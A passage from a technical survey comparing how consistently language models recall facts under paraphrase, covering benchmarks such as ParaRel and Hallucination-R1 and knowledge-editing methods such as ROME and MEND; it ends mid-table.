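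The additional variety in ParaTrex's paraphrases lowered consistency. Yang and colleagues tested BERT-large and RoBERTa-large with adapters, small extra layers that they trained to answer LAMA's original templates. BERT-large's consistency fell from 65.2% on ParaRel's wordings to 53.4% on ParaTrex's, and RoBERTa-large's fell from 60.4% to 55.2%. The drop is larger for BERT-large, so the choice of paraphrases can also change how two models compare.

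BERT-large's consistency was about seven points higher when Yang and colleagues compared paraphrases only with the original template instead of with one another, reaching 72.1% on ParaRel and 60.9% on ParaTrex. The adapters had been trained on the original template, which may have made its answers more typical. But tests of edits also compare paraphrases with one base prompt, so the higher figures are closer to the conditions of those tests.

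Without adapters, BERT-large scored 46.6% on ParaRel in this study. Elazar and colleagues reported 61.1%, and the score is probably lower here because the models could answer with any word. Even with adapters, the model sometimes filled in "It" where an official language belonged.

### Failures on questions first answered correctly

The newer measurements use ordinary questions and free-form answers. *Hallucination-R1* (September 2026) covers eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). It counts only questions that a model answers correctly in their original wording, so it is the closest of these studies to a test of *retention*, the share of paraphrases on which a model keeps its answer to the base prompt.

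The test works as follows.

1. The model answers each original question, with random sampling switched off so that the same input always gives the same answer. Questions it gets wrong drop out.
2. A separate model writes paraphrases of the remaining questions.
3. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether each paraphrase keeps the original meaning.
4. The first model answers the paraphrases. A wrong answer counts as a failure only if the judge has accepted the paraphrase.

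The questions come from SimpleQuestions and PopQA, which cover facts such as people's occupations, and from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. A language model grades the answers to SimpleQuestions and TruthfulQA, while PopQA answers must exactly match a reference answer. The table shows the results for SimpleQuestions and PopQA. "One" is the share of known questions that fail under a single paraphrase, and "any of five" is the share that fail under at least one of five.

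| Model | SimpleQuestions: correct at first (%) | One (%) | Any of five (%) | PopQA: correct at first (%) | One (%) | Any of five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.9 | 9.9 | 26.0 | 69.5 | 8.3 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.0 | 38.1 | 50.3 | 32.0 | 49.8 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 32.7 | 46.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.1 | 34.6 | 71.2 | 16.6 | 38.1 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 71.1 | 21.6 | 36.5 | 80.9 |
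| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.3 | 40.1 | 86.7 | 11.9 | 37.6 | 82.2 |

When questions were paraphrased once, GPT-5 kept about nine in ten of its correct answers, and 94% on TruthfulQA. The other models typically kept between half and two thirds. Size alone did not make a model more consistent. Qwen2.5-32B did no better than Llama-3.1-8B, which has a quarter as many parameters.

These paraphrases are harder than most. The instructions suggest double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, and the team trained the paraphrasing model by rewarding it for rewordings that made Qwen2.5-3B fail. Ordinary users would probably see fewer failures. However, the scoring also misses some failures, because a question whose paraphrase the judge rejects stays in the total and counts as a survival.

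That second effect explains most of the difference in failure rates between paraphrasing models on TruthfulQA. Qwen2.5-7B failed on 30% of known questions when an untrained 3-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases, 46% when the specially trained version wrote them, and 51% when DeepSeek-V3 did. But the judge accepted only 65% of the untrained model's paraphrases, compared with 87% and 98% for the other two. Dividing each failure rate by the acceptance rate gives roughly 47%, 52% and 52%. The training seems to have made more of the paraphrases usable, but it made them only slightly harder.

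Mistakes by the judge matter most for GPT-5 because it has few failures. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepted 87.5% of the TruthfulQA paraphrases, while people accepted 83% in a sample based on 100 questions. The sample is too small to establish that the judge was more lenient than people. If it was, the difference could account for a good part of GPT-5's 6.2% failure rate on TruthfulQA.

The failures also cluster on particular facts. If each paraphrase had an independent 9.9% chance of making GPT-5 fail, about 41% of its known SimpleQuestions items would fail under at least one of five paraphrases, but only 26% did. For DeepSeek-V3, the expected share under independence was 92%, and the observed share was 51%. An average therefore combines facts that a model gets right under almost any rewording with facts it gets right under very few.

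*Hallucination-R1* also reports results for all questions, whether or not the model knew the answer, in a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B. The model wrote up to eight paraphrases per question from SimpleQuestions. It answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 40.8% of questions, but all of them for only 10.8%. Fine-tuning on paraphrased questions paired with correct answers made the model more consistent without teaching it more of the tested facts. The share of questions it answered correctly under every wording rose to 19.1%, while the share it answered correctly under at least one fell to 35.9%.

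### How reliably one prompt identifies a known fact

Selecting questions by one correct answer lets in some lucky guesses. If the model then gets a paraphrase wrong, the error counts as a failure to retain a fact that the model may never have known.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) estimates the size of a related problem on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The study tested 15 models on 2,365 questions in 32 prompt formats, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. It calculated how reliably one format identifies the questions that are hard for a model across formats, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The lowest score was 0.04 and the highest was only 0.65, even though some models had 7 billion parameters.

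Using more formats helps. If g is the reliability of one format, the reliability of an average over n formats is

ng/[1 + (n − 1)g].

With g = 0.65, five formats would give 0.90. Lucky guesses are more common in multiple choice than in open questions, so the problem is probably smaller for SimpleQuestions. Still, requiring several correct answers before calling a fact known would give a cleaner baseline than requiring only one.

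### Changing the context instead of the question

Machine-written paraphrases can accidentally change the question being tested. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) avoid this by leaving the question as it is and adding a neutral sentence before it, on the same topic, that gives no clue to the answer. One of their examples begins "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" and asks which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019.

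They collect 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with neutral sentences added, then measure the distance between the two sets. Their score, cross-contextual consistency or C3, is

C3 = 1 − D,

where D is that distance on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that the added sentences made no difference to the mix of answers. The calculation does not use the correct answer, and it covers every question, including those the model gets wrong.

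The main comparison averages results over 16 models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that most of these models answer badly, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher C3 score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 82% of the time. The figure for agreement across paraphrases was 77%. Like the results on ParaRel*, this suggests that known facts are more consistent than unknown ones. Most SimpleQA questions fell into a group with both low accuracy and low C3, so an average over the whole set would be a poor measure of the consistency of known facts.

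C3 also cannot serve directly as a retention rate, because it separates the effect of context from ordinary randomness, while a retention rate measures how often the answer stays the same. Suppose a model answers a question with Paris half the time and Lyon half the time, whether or not a neutral sentence comes first. Its C3 would be close to 1 because the mix does not change, yet two of its answers would differ about half the time.

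### Repeated tries and close variants

The most recent measurement covers much newer models but hardly tests factual recall. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, such as listing the colors of certain letters in a picture of a neon sign. The tasks come in families of four closely related prompts. These prompts are more loosely connected than paraphrases, since they don't have to ask for the same piece of information.

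The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and for every family they succeeded at least once in four tries. But when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%, with individual models between 80.5% and 92.4%. This score covers all the tasks, not just those a model has already solved.

Much of that drop comes from requiring every answer in a series to be correct. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries would get all four right only 88.5% of the time, and a longer series would lower the figure further. This requirement makes a small error rate look large for edited and unedited facts alike.

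The choice of tasks also lowers the scores. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and they chose prompts on which a failure would seem absurd. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, which has little to do with recalling a fact such as the capital of Wales. The 85.8% is therefore evidence that strong models remain unreliable on some easy tasks, but it does not estimate how often they fail to recall a known fact when the question is reworded.

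### Why the figures do not form one series

The scores of 61% for BERT-large, 71% for LLaMA-65B and about 90% for GPT-5 can't be compared directly, because the same answers can score differently under different measures. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its original wording and in four of five paraphrases, but gets the fifth wrong. ParaRel's method compares all 15 pairs among the six wordings, of which 10 match, so consistency is 67%. Retention is 80%, because four of the five paraphrases keep the correct answer. On the worst-of-five measure, the question is a failure.

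ParaRel also counts a repeated mistake as consistent, whereas *Hallucination-R1* would exclude the question from the start. Agreement is easier on ParaRel, which has lists of possible answers, than on *Hallucination-R1*, which uses deliberately difficult paraphrases. Because both the tests and the models differ, only running both models on both tests could show how much each difference contributes.

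The failure rate under one paraphrase is the most useful of the recent figures as a baseline for unedited facts, because it measures how often a model fails on facts it knows when the wording changes. GPT-5 retains roughly 90% to 94% of known facts under one paraphrase, while the tested open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters retain roughly 45% to 65%, depending on the model and the question set. The lower range is more relevant to most editing experiments, since methods such as ROME need access to a model's weights and OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's.

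## Why unedited facts fail under rewording

A model may answer a question correctly but get a reworded version wrong for at least four reasons. It may not know the fact, and so guess differently each time. It may rely on a cue, such as the nationality a name suggests. It may have learned the fact from too few wordings, or from texts that contradict each other. Researchers have mostly studied these causes one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

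The cause of a failure under rewording matters for judging edits because an edit supplies the model with a fact. If an unedited fact fails because the model never learned it, that is no reason to expect an edited fact to fail too.

### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned her birthplace, or it may only be reacting to a Swedish-sounding name. Its accuracy score is the same in both cases. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) developed PrISM, which applies three criteria to a model's answer to tell these cases apart.

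1. The answer must be the right type of thing, such as a place after "was born in". If the model continues with "the" or "a", it is writing ordinary text and not completing a fact.
2. The model must be confident. The answer has to be among its top three predictions for at least five of ParaRel's paraphrases.
3. The answer must not depend on a heuristic, meaning a shortcut based on the surface of the name or the prompt.

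A correct answer that meets all three criteria counts as exact recall. A confident answer that depends on a shortcut counts as a heuristic. An answer that appears under only one paraphrase counts as guesswork. The procedure leaves out the cases in between.

The confidence test is looser than ParaRel's consistency score because the answer never has to be the model's first choice. It is also stricter for some relations than for others. An answer had to appear under at least five templates, which meant all five for birthplace but only five of the 16 for country of origin.

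Three filters detect shortcuts. One checks whether the answer appears in the subject's name. Another prompts the model for the city or country where the name is common. The last replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and checks whether the model still ranks the same answer highly. Because these filters miss some shortcuts, the researchers also used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether a model could have memorized a fact.

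Heuristic answers were collected by asking about invented people and things, since a model can't know anything about them. GPT-2 XL still named Ukraine as the country of "Serok Nuvrome" under six templates, and Canada as the country of "Balo Windhair" under five. A cue in the name stays the same when the question is reworded, so it can make a model look consistent about something it doesn't know. Cues in the template change with the wording, which would tend to make the model inconsistent.

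The table shows how many pairs of a query and an answer the team collected.

| Type of answer | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesswork | 3,282 | 2,917 | 2,822 |
| Heuristics | 8,352 | 8,414 | 9,224 |
| Exact recall | 1,322 | 5,481 | 5,995 |

These numbers don't estimate how often each type occurs, because the researchers wanted clean examples of each and the number of heuristic answers depends on how many names they invented. The exact-recall row is more informative because it draws on the same collection of real facts for every model. Its examples cover 191 different facts for GPT-2 XL and 601 for the larger Llama.

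Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which Meng and colleagues had treated as known facts. They found that 510 of the answers might come from heuristics: 335 from the template, 155 from the name and 20 from both. Some 365 prompts were about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorized the fact. Only about 478 prompts, or 40%, had a popular enough subject and no detected heuristic.

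The true share of recalled facts could be higher, because the filters show only that a shortcut was available. Most people called Giuseppe are Italian, for example, so the name filter will also catch citizenships that the model did memorize. The true share could also be lower, because the audit had only one prompt per fact and so could not detect guesses.

The types of answer also differ inside the model. The team used causal tracing, which garbles the subject's name, then restores the network's internal activity at one place at a time to see where the original answer comes back. For recalled facts, the effect of restoring activity peaked in the middle feed-forward layers at the last piece of the subject's name, which is the region ROME edits. Heuristic answers showed no such peak. Blocking the flow of information from the subject to the end of the prompt lowered the probability of recalled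 answers by about 80% but raised the probability of answers suggested by the template.

A template with a strong default answer might therefore override an edited fact just as it overrides a native one. Saynova and colleagues did not test edits, but if this happens, some failures come from the template and would affect any fact.

Inconsistency that comes from guessing does not excuse an inconsistent edit. Suppose a model never learned where an obscure politician was born and names five different cities when the question is worded five ways. If someone then edits in the right city and the model still names five different cities, the edit has failed. Including many unknown facts in a native baseline would make that failure look normal.

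But guessing can't explain all native inconsistency, since BERT-large also gave conflicting answers about facts that some template retrieved.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't always retrieve

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones in 13 models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and tested each in two ways.

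To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original Wikipedia text, typically about 100 words, up to just before the answer, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test whether the model knew the fact, they asked it four questions without the text. Two asked for the club, in different wordings, and two for the band. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable responses were correct, and it knew a fact only if it passed all four questions.

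The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Less popular facts were harder to retrieve. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. It could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited.

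Reversing a question apparently hinders recall more than rewording it does. In 104 statistical tests, scores on questions worded like the source did not differ significantly from scores on natural rewordings. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse.

However, equal scores don't mean the model got the same facts right. If it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of two wordings, up to 40 facts could be right under only one of them. The tests show that neither style of question was harder overall, but they don't show that the model answered consistently.

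*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) provides further evidence that models store facts they fail to give. It used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers that a model already gave occasionally. The model then gave them more reliably, even though the training supplied no new facts. Failures to give a stored fact are a better comparison for edits than guesses are, because an edited fact is also present in the model.

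### Learning a fact from too few wordings

A stored fact can be hard to retrieve if the training text always presented it in the same form. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tested this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving details such as birth date, university and employer.

After this pretraining, they taught the model to answer questions about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. The model had read those people's biographies but had never seen questions about them. The results depended on how the biographies had presented each person.

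| Biographies used in pretraining | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7 |
| One per person, with the sentences in random order | 4.4 |
| Five differently worded, with the facts in the same order | 41 |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five differently worded, with the facts in random order | 96.6 |

The models trained on one biography per person memorized the text almost perfectly but couldn't use it to answer questions. More repetition did not help, and a model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes over the data.

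Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause by training a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal activity. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model seemed to have learned something like "the person with this birthday and this university works here". When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could predict nearly every detail as soon as the model had read the person's name.

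The order of the facts mattered more than their wording. Shuffling the same sentences raised accuracy to 70%, while rewording them without shuffling raised it to only 41%. This is stronger evidence that a model's recall of a fact can depend on the text before it than that it can depend on the wording of a single sentence.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, controlled the amount of exposure more directly. They trained tiny models on 100 artificial facts, using ten types of random sequence as templates. Each fact appeared about equally often in total, but in one to nine of the templates. When facts appeared in only one or two templates, the models recalled them almost perfectly in those templates but often failed in the others. Longer training didn't fix this, except when the facts always occupied the same positions. Spreading facts over many templates slowed learning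 but eventually gave the best results. Because the sequences were not real language, the experiment shows that seeing facts in too few templates can cause this failure, but not how often it does so in ordinary models.

A few paraphrases of each fact may be enough to avoid the problem. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), which fine-tuned a Llama model on facts about companies, accuracy started to level off at about three paraphrases per fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) nevertheless used 200 to 300 short documents per subject in each language, to mimic how facts appear in real text.

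Real models also have an advantage over the ones that Allen-Zhu and Li trained. In another of their experiments, a model answered questions about people with only one biography better when its training data also included several varied biographies of other people, whom they call celebrities. Internet text covers plenty of real celebrities, so a model trained on it may be able to retrieve a fact that appeared in only one wording.

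### Adding facts during pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied facts in more realistic conditions. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a model whose developers published its intermediate versions and training data, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. Each passage appeared ten times in identical form, ten times in different paraphrases, or only once. Repeated passages came 100 training steps apart.

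The team then measured the probability of the right ending in three types of sentence:

- a memorization test, which repeated a sentence from the passage;
- a paraphrase test, which reworded that sentence;
- a composition test, which required the model to combine several sentences.

Each time the model saw a passage, the probability it assigned to the correct ending rose, then fell as training continued on other text. The immediate rise was largest for memorization and smallest for composition. When the model saw paraphrases instead of identical copies, the difference between the memorization and paraphrase tests almost disappeared.

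Identical copies produced larger immediate gains on all three tests, including the paraphrase test, but the model generally forgot them faster. By the end of the experiment, the two methods had raised the probabilities by similar amounts. Chang and colleagues describe the forgetting with the formula

ΔR ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁),

where R is the share of the original gain that remains, t₁ and t₂ are numbers of training steps since the peak, and a larger a means faster forgetting. On the paraphrase test, a was 0.24 with identical copies and 0.20 with paraphrases for the earliest version of the 7-billion-parameter model. It was 0.25 and 0.23 for the middle version, and 0.21 with either method for the latest. Varied wording therefore helped the model remember, but not by much, and the benefit on this test had vanished by the latest version.

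These results are much less dramatic than the rise from 9.7% to 96.6% in the biography experiment. The two experiments measured different things, and a higher probability doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. OLMo had also trained on hundreds of billions of words of ordinary text before it trained on the new facts, which may have taught it to retrieve facts from varied prompts.

The experiment also suggests why models lack some facts altogether. If a fact appears too rarely, the model loses each small gain before the fact appears again, so the gains never add up. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between appearances at which gains still add up. If a fact appears at longer intervals than this, the model's answers about it would be guesses, however varied the fact's wording in training.

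O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3 models on invented facts. One group of models was trained on a fact repeated in two fixed formats, and another on 24 varied examples of it, including rewordings, questions and consequences. The models had already finished pretraining, so these were edited facts, but the comparison still isolates the effect of the training examples.

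The team graded answers by a strict standard, which required answering the question, and a lenient one, which required only giving the relevant fact. For example, one invented metal, Zorvathine, melts when it gets colder than −10°C. If the question is whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen, an answer that gives only the fact that the metal melts in the cold passes the lenient standard but not the strict one. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones after repetition, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied training.

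Most of the difference came from questions that required the model to use the fact. In a test that repeated the statement for much longer, accuracy stayed high on direct and paraphrased questions. So a pretrained model can learn a fact from one repeated statement and still answer a reworded question about it, at least immediately after training.

Varied examples had a larger advantage over repeated statements after the models had learned 20 facts in a row. Strict accuracy on the first 19 facts was 46% with varied examples and 1% with repeated statements. In a further experiment, this advantage depended on how the models learned the later facts. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while using them for the earlier fact itself made no clear difference.

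An edit made from one sentence most resembles an unedited fact that the model has seen often but in few wordings, such as a company's founding date that thousands of web pages copy from the same press release. If the model gives that date only when the question resembles the press release, an edit that fails in the same way is behaving like an unedited fact learned from similarly few wordings.

The comparison best fits fine-tuning on a single sentence. ROME also uses one wording of the relation, but it ties the new fact to the subject's name, so it should avoid the problem that Allen-Zhu and Li found. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses thousands of varied texts, so limited exposure is a poor explanation for a fact that still fails under rewording.

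### Contradictions in the training text

Even a fact that appears often and in many wordings can be unstable if its sources disagree. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) checked 700 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia and confirmed that 23 contradicted something else on the site. The estimated rate of 3.3% is a minimum because the search may have missed some contradictions. The wider web probably contains more.

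In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people to study which version a model adopts. One version might be written like a newspaper article and the other like a novel. The model assigned a higher probability to the newspaper-style version in 63.9% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. It also preferred correctly spelled text to misspelled text in 59.5% of comparisons.

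A model could give the newspaper's answer to a formal question and the novel's answer to a literary one. Li and colleagues tested this by rewriting the test statements in the style of a novel. The model still favored the newspaper's version, in 64.8% of comparisons, and the researchers concluded that the style of the test had no significant effect.

The average hides large changes, though. The preference for the newspaper's version fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for university subjects. If both tests used the same model and people, the model must have switched versions for at least 23% of the birth dates. The new wording changed many individual preferences without consistently favoring the novels.

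In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied how such conflicts develop inside four models. They continued training each model on short biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model without the contradictions. They estimated what each model would predict at every layer.

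In GPT-2 XL, both copies became steadily more certain until layer 40 of 48. After that, the copy without contradictions continued to become more certain, while the copy with contradictions became less certain as it gave more probability to competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern. A model that is still uncertain in its final layers could plausibly change its answer after a small change in wording. This explanation is likely but not demonstrated, because Pham and colleagues measured uncertainty, not agreement across paraphrases.

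Replacing a fact creates a conflict. When an editor changes Gazi University's location from Ankara to Glasgow, the model has already learned from pretraining that the university is in Ankara. A native fact with two well-supported answers may therefore be a fairer comparison for this edit than a fact that no source disputes. If an edit instead adds a fact about a newly invented subject, the model has no old answer, so this kind of conflict can't explain the edit's failures.

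## Edited and unedited facts on the same tests

When a language model is edited to place Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara, the new answer competes with its original one. This edit comes from CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues adapted from ParaRel. They ran all the same tests on unedited and edited models, so original and edited facts are scored the same way on the same prompts.

CounterFact has 21,919 records. On each prompt, its score compares the probabilities of only two answers, the true object (for example, Ankara) and a false one (Glasgow). For an unedited model, the score is the share of prompts on which the model favors the false object. GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on base prompts and 24.7% on paraphrases, so it favored the true object on about 77.8% and 75.3%.

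The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. The last column covers neighbors such as the Turkish Red Crescent, for which the model should still favor the true object.

| Version of GPT-2 XL | Base prompts: false object favored (%) | Paraphrases: false object favored (%) | Neighbors: true object favored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
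| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

A high paraphrase score means little if the edit also changes the model's answers to neighbor prompts. The version of MEND that Meng and colleagues trained on CounterFact had the best paraphrase score, 97.0%, but favored the true object on only 5.5% of neighbor prompts. It had apparently learned to give the new answer to almost any similar question. ROME did nearly as well on paraphrases and hardly affected the answers to neighbor prompts.

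### Limits on native retention

GPT-2 XL favored the true object almost as often on paraphrases as on base prompts, but not necessarily for the same facts, since the model could lose some facts under rewording and gain others. Meng and colleagues did not report how much the two sets of facts overlap, but their averages set limits on the overlap, and therefore on retention.

Let b be the share of base prompts on which the unedited model favors the true object, and q the same share for paraphrases. The share of cases in which it favors the true object both times can't be larger than the smaller of b and q. It also can't be smaller than b + q − 1, which is what remains if no fact fails both times. Dividing by b gives

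(b + q − 1)/b ≤ retention ≤ min(b, q)/b.

With b = 0.778 and q = 0.753, native retention in GPT-2 XL must lie between 68% and 97%.

For most of the edits, the paraphrase score is a close estimate of retention, because nearly every edit succeeded on its base prompt. The formula gives retention of 48% to 49% for constrained fine-tuning, 65% to 66% for MEND and 96% for ROME. Retention for constrained fine-tuning is far lower than native inconsistency could explain, and for ROME it is near the top of the native range.

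MEND falls only two or three points below the range, and each score involved has a margin of error of about one point. But native retention is unlikely to be at the bottom of the range, because GPT-2 XL would then never favor the false object under both wordings of the same fact, and it could easily fail both for a fact it has not learned. Native retention would be 75% if failures on the two wordings were unrelated, and higher if they tended to coincide. MEND therefore probably falls short of native retention by at least nine points.

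Meng and colleagues also tested two smaller versions of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. The table compares each model's native range with the paraphrase scores of the edits.

| Model | Native retention, possible range (%) | Constrained fine-tuning (%) | MEND (%) | ROME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, 345 million | 63–97 | 68.5 | not tested | 96.4 |
| GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 64–95 | 63.0 | not tested | 96.3 |
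| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 68–97 | 48.7 | 65.4 | 96.4 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 78–97 | 47.9 | 53.6 | 99.1 |

On GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning and MEND both score more than 20 points below the range for unedited facts. ROME scores slightly above it, but the unedited scores have margins of error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could be chance. Constrained fine-tuning did worse on the larger models, and GPT-2 Medium is the only model on which its edited facts might fail no more often than unedited ones.

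Some of the paraphrases are strange. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) print one about where the composer Leonardo Balada worked that opens with an unrelated sentence about an army training camp. Such prompts poorly imitate how people reword questions, but they are equally strange for edited and unedited models.

A more serious problem is that comparing two answers ignores how far apart their probabilities are. On average, unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true object a probability 4.8 percentage points higher than the false one on base prompts, and 5.0 points higher on paraphrases. After a ROME edit, the new object's probability was 97.9 points higher than the old one's on the base prompt but 62.7 points higher on paraphrases. The gap fell from 70.9 points to 12.2 with MEND, and from 91.5 to 28.9 with constrained fine-tuning.

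ROME therefore kept almost every fact by the pass-or-fail score but lost more than a third of its lead. The native lead didn't shrink on average, though gains on some facts may have offset losses on others. ROME's high retention is real, but it is partly because the method wrote new facts far more strongly than the model held its native ones, so an edit could lose much of its lead and still pass.

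### Consistency before and after an edit

CounterFact replaces true answers with false ones. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) studied the more practical case of correcting mistakes. They used ParaRel's pairwise score to measure how consistently a model answered the same questions before and after the correction.

They trained separate copies of BART-base, a model with roughly 100 million parameters, for two tasks. One was answering questions from zsRE, about a third of which come with paraphrases. The other was completing facts about people from the database Wikidata5m, each with four paraphrases. An improved version of KE, the editor that uses an auxiliary network to predict weight changes, then corrected the model's wrong answers.

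| Questions | zsRE: consistency (%) | Wikidata5m: consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly, no edit | 91.8 | 37.2 |
| Answered wrongly, before the edit | 61.4 | 24.7 |
| The same wrongly answered questions, after the edit | 94.5 | 84.6 |

On zsRE, editing made the model about as consistent on its former mistakes as it already was on the questions it got right. On Wikidata5m, the edited facts were more than twice as consistent as the correct unedited ones.

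The Wikidata5m test was harder on native facts than it first appears. Its paraphrases change the person's name as well as the relation. For example, "Mary Good" with "award received" becomes "Mary Lowe Good" with "winner of". Many of its questions also have several correct answers. Mary Good received the Garvan-Olin Medal and belongs to the Arkansas Women's Hall of Fame, so a model that names one and then the other is correct both times but loses points for consistency. An edit directs the model toward a single answer, which removes some of this harmless variation.

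The editor also had an advantage, because its training rewarded weight changes that carried over to paraphrases. Hase and colleagues trained the editor with and without that reward. The reward made no difference to its success on zsRE paraphrases, but raised it by about 17 percentage points on Wikidata5m. As a baseline, the team also tried ordinary gradient descent, training the model on only the one question and its correct answer. After gradient descent, 94.4% of zsRE paraphrases received the same answer as the edited question, compared with 94.7% for the editor. On Wikidata5m, the figures were 68.8% and 80.7%.

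These percentages compare each paraphrase with the edited question, not with every other paraphrase, so they aren't strictly comparable with those in the table. But they suggest that training on paraphrases was not needed for a high score on zsRE, and that this training explains only part of the improvement on Wikidata5m.

On Wikidata5m, consistency after editing was 90.1% for facts on which the model had given the same wrong answer under every wording before editing, and 77.1% for facts on which it had never given the same answer twice. On zsRE, the edits worked about equally well in both cases. An editor can produce a fairly consistent answer even where the model had none before, which is evidence against the idea that no method can make models like these consistent.

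The edits that made the model more consistent also changed its other answers. A single edit left only 80.5% of them unchanged on zsRE and 63.5% on Wikidata5m. When the team asked about another fact about the same person, such as where Mary Good studied instead of what she won, the answer changed more than half the time. If some of those answers changed to the newly inserted one, part of the consistency came from the model repeating it too widely. Overall accuracy hardly fell, because most changes replaced one wrong answer with another. On zsRE, the model kept about 96% of its correct answers and 75% of its incorrect ones.

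Several edits in a row did more damage. Hase and colleagues trained a version of the editor to make ten successive edits. On zsRE, 92.2% of paraphrases still received the same answer as the edited question, but fewer than half of the model's other answers were unchanged.

BART-base is also small, and the team had trained each copy for one narrow task. Its high scores show that consistent edits are possible, but edits to a general-purpose model have to be consistent across many more kinds of question.

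Unedited models can also be logically inconsistent. Hase and colleagues trained other models to judge statements as true or false, and tested them on pairs in which one statement, such as "A viper is a vertebrate", implies another, such as "A viper has a brain". When a model judged the first statement correctly, it also judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time. A model that rejects the second statement should also reject the first, but these models did so only 16.5% of the time.

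### Logical restatements and downstream facts

A model that scores poorly on logic after an edit may thus have scored no better before it. Hase and colleagues made this comparison under controlled conditions in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, the 2024 paper that set out three possible causes of an uneven edit. They invented a world in which they could calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe before and after each edit.

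1. They took people, places and organizations from Wikidata and wrote simple sentences about them, such as one stating where a person studied. They also wrote sentences using "not", "and" and "or", and sentences marking a claim as true or false.
2. They made some facts depend on others. For example, a person's school determined the probabilities of different occupations.
3. They trained a model with 83 million parameters from scratch on 204 million tokens of this text. It memorized more than 90% of the 100,000 basic facts.
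4. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. This is a statistical model that updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory, so it could supply the right response to each edit.
5. They made 5,000 edits using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights alone.

The edits almost always worked on their own prompts, where accuracy rose from 96% to 100%. The team tested the logical sentences by measuring how badly the model's probabilities broke the rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. A zero in the table would mean that no rule was broken.

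| Type of sentence | Error before editing | Error after editing |
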